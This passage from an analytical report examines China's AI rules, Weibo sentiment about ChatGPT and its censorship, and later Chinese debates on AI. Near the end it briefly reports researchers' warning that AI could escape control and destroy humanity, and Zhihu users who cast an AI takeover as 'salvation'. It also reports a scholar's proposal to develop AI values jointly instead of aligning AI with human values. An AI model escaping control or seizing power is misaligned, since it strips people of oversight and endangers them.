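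In both cases the public was angry at a company over a consumer or school product. Megvii's police work had a different outcome. The only government penalty in Arcesati's timeline of the company came from the United States, which put Megvii on a trade blacklist in October 2019.

### Technology companies and the privacy law

From 2020, Chinese regulators investigated Alibaba, Tencent and other companies over their handling of users' data and possible monopolistic practices. In August 2021, the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law. Mao and Shi-Kupfer write that these developments "have been related to" the concerns in the posts they studied, but do not claim that the posts caused them.

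They were right to be cautious. People had been writing about privacy on WeChat for years before the law, so the debate may have influenced it. But the legislature had already put the law on its agenda in 2018, and the party-state had its own interest in reducing the power of large platforms. The law also addressed a concern of scholars rather than Zhihu users, and no comparable law on AI and jobs followed. If the debate about AI ethics did influence the privacy law, experts with access to officials probably mattered more than ordinary users.

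Arcesati gives the public more credit, arguing that consumer anger played a key role in stricter data rules. In 2018, for example, internet users attacked Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, for saying that Chinese people were more willing to trade privacy for convenience. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's keywords could easily have missed such anger, so their low figure for privacy on Zhihu is weak evidence against Arcesati. However, Arcesati shows only that anger came before regulation and has no evidence from inside the regulators about why they acted.

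The law brought companies' conduct closer to the published principles. Companies may no longer use automated decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices, a practice that writers on WeChat had criticised.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer write that the new measures "put no constraints on how AI can be used by the government". This slightly overstates the case, because the law also requires state bodies to stay within their legal powers when they handle personal information. But they do not need consent to handle it for their legal duties, and they need not notify people when that would obstruct those duties. While the law was still a draft, the MERICS report predicted in a note that it would hardly limit surveillance, because officials could always invoke national security or the public interest. In practice, Mao and Shi-Kupfer's statement is probably close to the truth.

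### The rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has written the country's strongest AI rules. In early 2022 the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, called the regulator's approach the most mature and rule-based in the Chinese government.

On 11 April 2023 the regulator published draft rules for services that generate text, images and other content. According to DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of specialists, the draft would have made companies responsible for everything their systems produced. It would also have required them to make sure that training data was accurate and lawful, and to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public.

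In discussing the draft, the China Spektrum report describes China as an international leader in trying to regulate the technology and prohibit false information. It also describes a reflex of political control, since AI output had to reflect "core socialist values" and not undermine state power. These two readings are hard to separate, because a ban on false information can protect users from invented facts and the government from criticism. The report's introduction wrongly describes the draft as already adopted.

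Public anxiety is an unlikely cause of the draft, since most of the Weibo comments that China Spektrum examined at the time were neutral or optimistic about ChatGPT. Matt Sheehan, a contributor to the forum, pointed out that rules in force since January already covered AI-generated text, but regulators had written them with deepfakes in mind. ChatGPT then made chatbots the more urgent problem. Paul Triolo, another contributor, described alarm in the censorship system, which could not control a chatbot by blocking keywords.

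The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. They softened several of the draft's demands. Companies must now take effective measures to make output more accurate, rather than guarantee that it is true. Research and development that does not lead to a public service is exempt. They kept the requirement on socialist values. The government relaxed rules that would have slowed companies down but kept those that served political control, which is consistent with wanting both growth and control.

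The final rules narrow the gap for ordinary users by requiring providers to act against discrimination, protect personal information and handle complaints. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover systems that a police force or ministry uses internally.

### Ethics review and the Cybersecurity Law

Part of the 2021 norms became mandatory in December 2023, when trial measures on ethics review took effect. The science ministry and nine other departments issued the measures, which require universities, research institutes and companies that work on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must carry out a second review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The last category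 suggests that officials count a threat to political control as an ethical risk.

The measures narrow the gap, because certain systems must now be examined before they are used. How much they narrow it depends on the review committees. Institutions appoint their own, and Megvii's absent committee member is a reason for doubt. State universities and research institutes must comply, but a police force that buys a finished system probably does not have to, since the review is for research and development.

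In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect with the other amendments on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives AI ethics a place in national law but does little to narrow the gap between published principles and practice, because the article sets no specific duties or penalties for developers and does not restrict how state bodies use AI.

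## Enthusiasm, deleted posts and dissent since ChatGPT

In the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about twice as many comments on Weibo welcomed the chatbot as expressed worry about it. Drinhausen, Shi-Kupfer and Sophie Reiß reported this in the third China Spektrum report, which MERICS published in June 2023. They also found that some of the posts about ChatGPT that Weibo had deleted expressed the same worries about jobs and society as the comments that stayed online.

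### What Weibo users wrote about ChatGPT

Nobody in China could use ChatGPT legally, but many people reached it through a VPN, software that gets around the country's internet blocks. People well beyond the IT industry discussed it. Drinhausen, Shi-Kupfer and Reiß searched Weibo for "ChatGPT", filtering for popular posts. The results dated from 9 December 2022 to 13 March 2023, before the draft rules on generative AI came out. Of the 530 comments they analysed, 32% were optimistic, 15% were mainly worried and 53% were neutral.

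Some optimists hoped for economic growth. One wrote that existing methods could no longer make the economy more efficient, and that ChatGPT showed a way to raise productivity again. Another expected unimaginable changes and pointed to what AI had already done in structural biology. The account Chongqingbus, which may belong to a bus company judging by its name, listed the chatbot's skills, from finding bugs in code to composing music. The report does not give the number of comments from organisations.

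Many of the worried users wrote about jobs. One said that China already had plenty of humanities graduates who could not find decent work, and that ChatGPT would make their search harder. Others feared false information, or that chatbots would gain a monopoly on interpreting the world. The example given for this fear is a partly joking complaint that ChatGPT talks like an expert on everything, makes things up when it is out of its depth, and then asks for leniency because it is only a language model. The user compared it to a middle-aged online pundit with a large following, mocking Chinese celebrities as much as the software.

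The chapter's title refers to "more enthusiasm" than worry, although more than half of the comments showed neither. In the text, Drinhausen, Shi-Kupfer and Reiß describe the mood more cautiously as pragmatic and calm. They do not define "neutral", so the category may include comments that named both a benefit and a risk. They also do not describe their coding rules or any check that coders agreed with each other. The percentages are therefore rough, but a few doubtful cases would not close a gap of 90 comments.

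The popularity filter, which favours comments that already had an audience, is a bigger concern. According to MERICS, the authorities tolerated the use of ChatGPT but tried to stop the subject from reaching a large public on Weibo. If so, the sample came from the popular posts that censors had most reason to target.

### What Weibo deleted

The website FreeWeibo preserves posts deleted from Weibo. Drinhausen, Shi-Kupfer and Reiß sorted its posts about ChatGPT by subject. They write that 22% criticised China's lack of innovation and 19% concerned politically sensitive questions that users had asked the chatbot. Their chart gives 21% for the first group, probably because of rounding or a misprint, since its eight shares add up to 99%. The chart has no category for political questions. The 19% seems to belong to "interaction with ChatGPT", which could include harmless conversations.

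Many users asked the chatbot whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. It first answered yes but later gave an ambivalent reply. It is unclear who or what caused the change.

The other deleted posts dealt with ChatGPT's social consequences (including unemployment and loneliness), its ban in China, how to register, stock market speculation, comparisons with Baidu's Ernie Bot, and miscellaneous subjects. Weibo also removed tutorials and paid offers for getting around the ban. Drinhausen, Shi-Kupfer and Reiß suggest two motives: the popularity of an American chatbot embarrassed China's AI industry, and the authorities saw a security problem. In Gansu province, police arrested a man on suspicion of using ChatGPT to write a false report of a train accident.

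Yet some people could say in public that China was behind. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, compared building such a chatbot to football, where everyone knows the rules but it is hard to play as well as Messi. Yin Qi, the chief executive of Megvii, told the Chinese press that three years of Covid restrictions had held back the exchange of capital and knowledge. Censors apparently objected less to the idea that China lagged than to ordinary users complaining about it. Such complaints may prompt others to ask what became of the state's enormous investment, whereas a minister who admits the gap can also promise to close it.

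The FreeWeibo figures show what the deleted posts were about, but not how likely Weibo was to delete a post on each subject. If people wrote far more about innovation than about loneliness, innovation could lead the list even if censors treated both alike. Calculating a deletion rate would also require the number of posts on each subject that stayed online. Drinhausen, Shi-Kupfer and Reiß give no total for the deleted posts and acknowledge that they cannot determine exactly how heavily Weibo censored the subject.

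### How deletion could change the count

About 170 of the 530 comments were optimistic and 80 were worried, but deletions could have skewed this balance. If censors had removed another 90 worried comments before anyone searched for them, the two sides would originally have been level at about 170 each. The missing comments would have made up 14.5% of the original 620.

| Worried comments removed before the search | Optimistic | Worried | Neutral | Total |
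|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 (32%) | 80 (15%) | 280 (53%) | 530 |
| 27, a quarter of all worried comments | 170 (31%) | 107 (19%) | 280 (50%) | 557 |
| 90, just over half of all worried comments | 170 (27%) | 170 (27%) | 280 (45%) | 620 |

So censors could have created the optimists' lead by deleting fewer than 15% of all comments, but only if they deleted more than half of the worried ones and none of the optimistic ones. If they deleted only a quarter of the worried comments, optimists would still have led by 170 to 107 before the deletions. Neutral comments are the largest group in all three cases.

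The subjects of the deleted posts make such one-sided deletion unlikely. Someone who explains how to register for ChatGPT probably likes it, and someone who complains that China did not invent it may admire it too. Only the posts about social consequences clearly match the worried group, so deletion probably hid some enthusiasm as well as worry. The optimists' lead among popular Weibo comments was probably real, though its size is unknown. FreeWeibo also has no record of what people decided not to post.

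### Why the figures do not show a fall in worry

Mao and Shi-Kupfer classed 38.7% of their Zhihu posts from before 2021 as focused on risk. This figure and the 15% on Weibo measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that worry about AI fell by more than half. Unlike a search for "AI ethics", a search for "ChatGPT" in early 2023 also found people who were just trying out a new product. Weibo comments are also usually shorter than Zhihu answers and leave less room for reservations.

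The Weibo study also lacked the Zhihu study's category for comments that saw both risk and opportunity, so such comments may have been coded as neutral. To measure a trend, researchers would have to run the same search on the same platform in both periods and apply the same coding rules.

### Tao Dongfeng's warning about authoritarian rule

Tao Dongfeng, a professor of contemporary Chinese language and literature with liberal leanings, argues in *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age* that AI could lead to a new technological totalitarianism and fascism and also serve as its tool. ("Biopolitics" means the exercise of power over people's bodies and lives.) Shi-Kupfer introduced the essay for Sinification, a newsletter on debates within the Chinese establishment. Her introduction probably dates from 2026, since she wrote it after China Spektrum had ended. By then she was working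 on Chinaratrack, a project that analyses policy narratives across Chinese media channels.

Tao argues that rulers have until now needed ideological education or the threat of violence to secure absolute loyalty. With advanced technology, Tao writes, "simply implanting a tiny, completely invisible chip is sufficient". People who live under propaganda and threats can still obey outwardly and disagree in private. The chip is hypothetical, but a device that controlled belief would make even private disagreement impossible. Lan Jiang, the Nanjing philosopher, drew almost the opposite conclusion from brain–computer interfaces.

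Shi-Kupfer connects Tao's bleak view of human nature with discussions on Zhihu, where users imagine AI turning against humanity. Some describe this as "salvation" from a morally degenerate society. These users go beyond the fears in the 2021 study, because they seem to regard a machine takeover partly as a judgement on people.

The essay was still available on the Chinese internet when Shi-Kupfer wrote the introduction. She calls it courageous, given that Xi Jinping's government monitors and cracks down on people like Tao, and offers two possible reasons why it stayed online. The authorities may want to see how people react. Tao is also a master of "edge-ball". The term comes from table tennis, where it means a shot that clips the edge of the table, and Chinese writers use it for testing the limits of what is permissible without crossing them.

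There is more evidence for the second explanation. Tao draws mostly on foreign material, including fiction and works on Nazism, so readers have to draw any connection to their own government themselves. Zhu found a similar reliance on foreign examples in Chinese journals. The first explanation is almost impossible to test, because the authorities could be watching reactions to any article that stays online. The size of the audience may matter too. If censors mainly want to limit reach, as they apparently did with ChatGPT on Weibo, they have less to fear from an essay by a literature professor than from a popular post.

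In 2025, around the time of a military parade in Beijing, a Weibo user joked that women in the People's Liberation Army wear makeup but men do not. Weibo suspended the user for seven days for "spreading hatred", according to MERICS's *China's domestic debates under the shadow of geopolitics*. The joke was far milder than Tao's essay, but it appeared on a mass platform at a politically sensitive moment. Tao's case proves that such an argument can be published in China, but it doesn't show how many similar essays censors removed or editors refused.

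### AI in the debates of 2025 and 2026

The complaint that China lacked innovation became much less convincing in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that put Chinese AI at the global frontier. China's leaders responded with new confidence, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a substantial change from how the country saw itself just after ChatGPT appeared. Internet users were proud that a private Chinese company had succeeded, and the praise from abroad surprised some of them.

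The remarks on users' pride and surprise come from the November 2025 China Spektrum report by Alexander Davey, Christina Sadeler, Shi-Kupfer and Wutao Wen, which contains little else about AI. It covers price wars between Chinese companies, the country's cultural exports, and headlines on the news app Toutiao. Davey and Shi-Kupfer discussed China's view of itself in a December MERICS podcast, *Domestic debates on China's global impact, with Alexander Davey and Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, whose description does not mention AI. MERICS's *China Debates* page lists two other publications from May to August 2025, one on manufacturing and one on the trade war. China Spektrum thus seems never to have repeated its 2023 count of opinions on AI.

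Other sources show that establishment economists now discuss AI's effect on jobs. Sinocism's *Chinese Debates on a Fragmenting Global Order* (2026), a digest compiled by Sinification, includes a warning from Cai Fang that AI is pushing workers from highly productive sectors into less productive ones. This would reverse the usual course of economic development, in which workers leave farming for industry. Zhang Dandan and Li Jia expect AI to affect employment quickly and want a data-based early-warning system so that workers can retrain in time.

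In 2023, Weibo deleted some posts about unemployment caused by ChatGPT, though the comment about humanities graduates stayed online long enough for the China Spektrum team to find it. The economists' articles may mean that there is now more room to discuss the subject, or that economists have more leeway than ordinary users, since an economist who proposes a warning system is offering the government help, while an unemployed graduate's complaint may sound like an accusation.

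Younger scholars have raised more political questions. The translation blog post *2025* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises an October 2025 conference of young Chinese scholars living in China and abroad. They discussed political pressure on AI models, including DeepSeek and foreign ones, and the biases of mainstream models, which are built mostly in the United States. They also discussed inequality within China, where highly paid AI work is concentrated in the east and poorly paid data labelling in the west. Because some participants live abroad, the conference is weaker evidence than Tao's essay of what people can say inside China.

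Warnings of human extinction can appear in party-state media. Cowhig (2026) translates a Global Times report that Guangming Online carried on 10 September 2026. In it, three researchers at the American company Anthropic warn that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. But the warning comes from Americans and concerns a technology that American companies are developing. MERICS found that the leading headlines on Toutiao in 2025 consistently portrayed the United States as a failing power, and the warning fits that picture. Its publication is therefore weak evidence of how much alarm a Chinese author could express about a Chinese company.

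Chinese academics do criticise empty ethical promises. In a journal issue on the ethical governance of AI, Yang Jin and Du Yanyong examine "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as a cover, and distinguish hypocritical motives from false results. In the same issue, Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that humans and AI should develop their values together, through mutual benefit and recognition, instead of people simply aligning AI with human values.

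The issue also contains a survey by Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and colleagues that ranks values in AI by how sensitive the public is to them. Censors cannot delete survey answers the way they delete posts, although respondents may still be careful about what they admit. The ranking could help test whether the public cares less about privacy than scholars do, as the comparison of Zhihu and WeChat suggested. It could not confirm that optimists outnumber worriers, because people can care strongly about privacy or fairness and still expect AI to do more good than harm.
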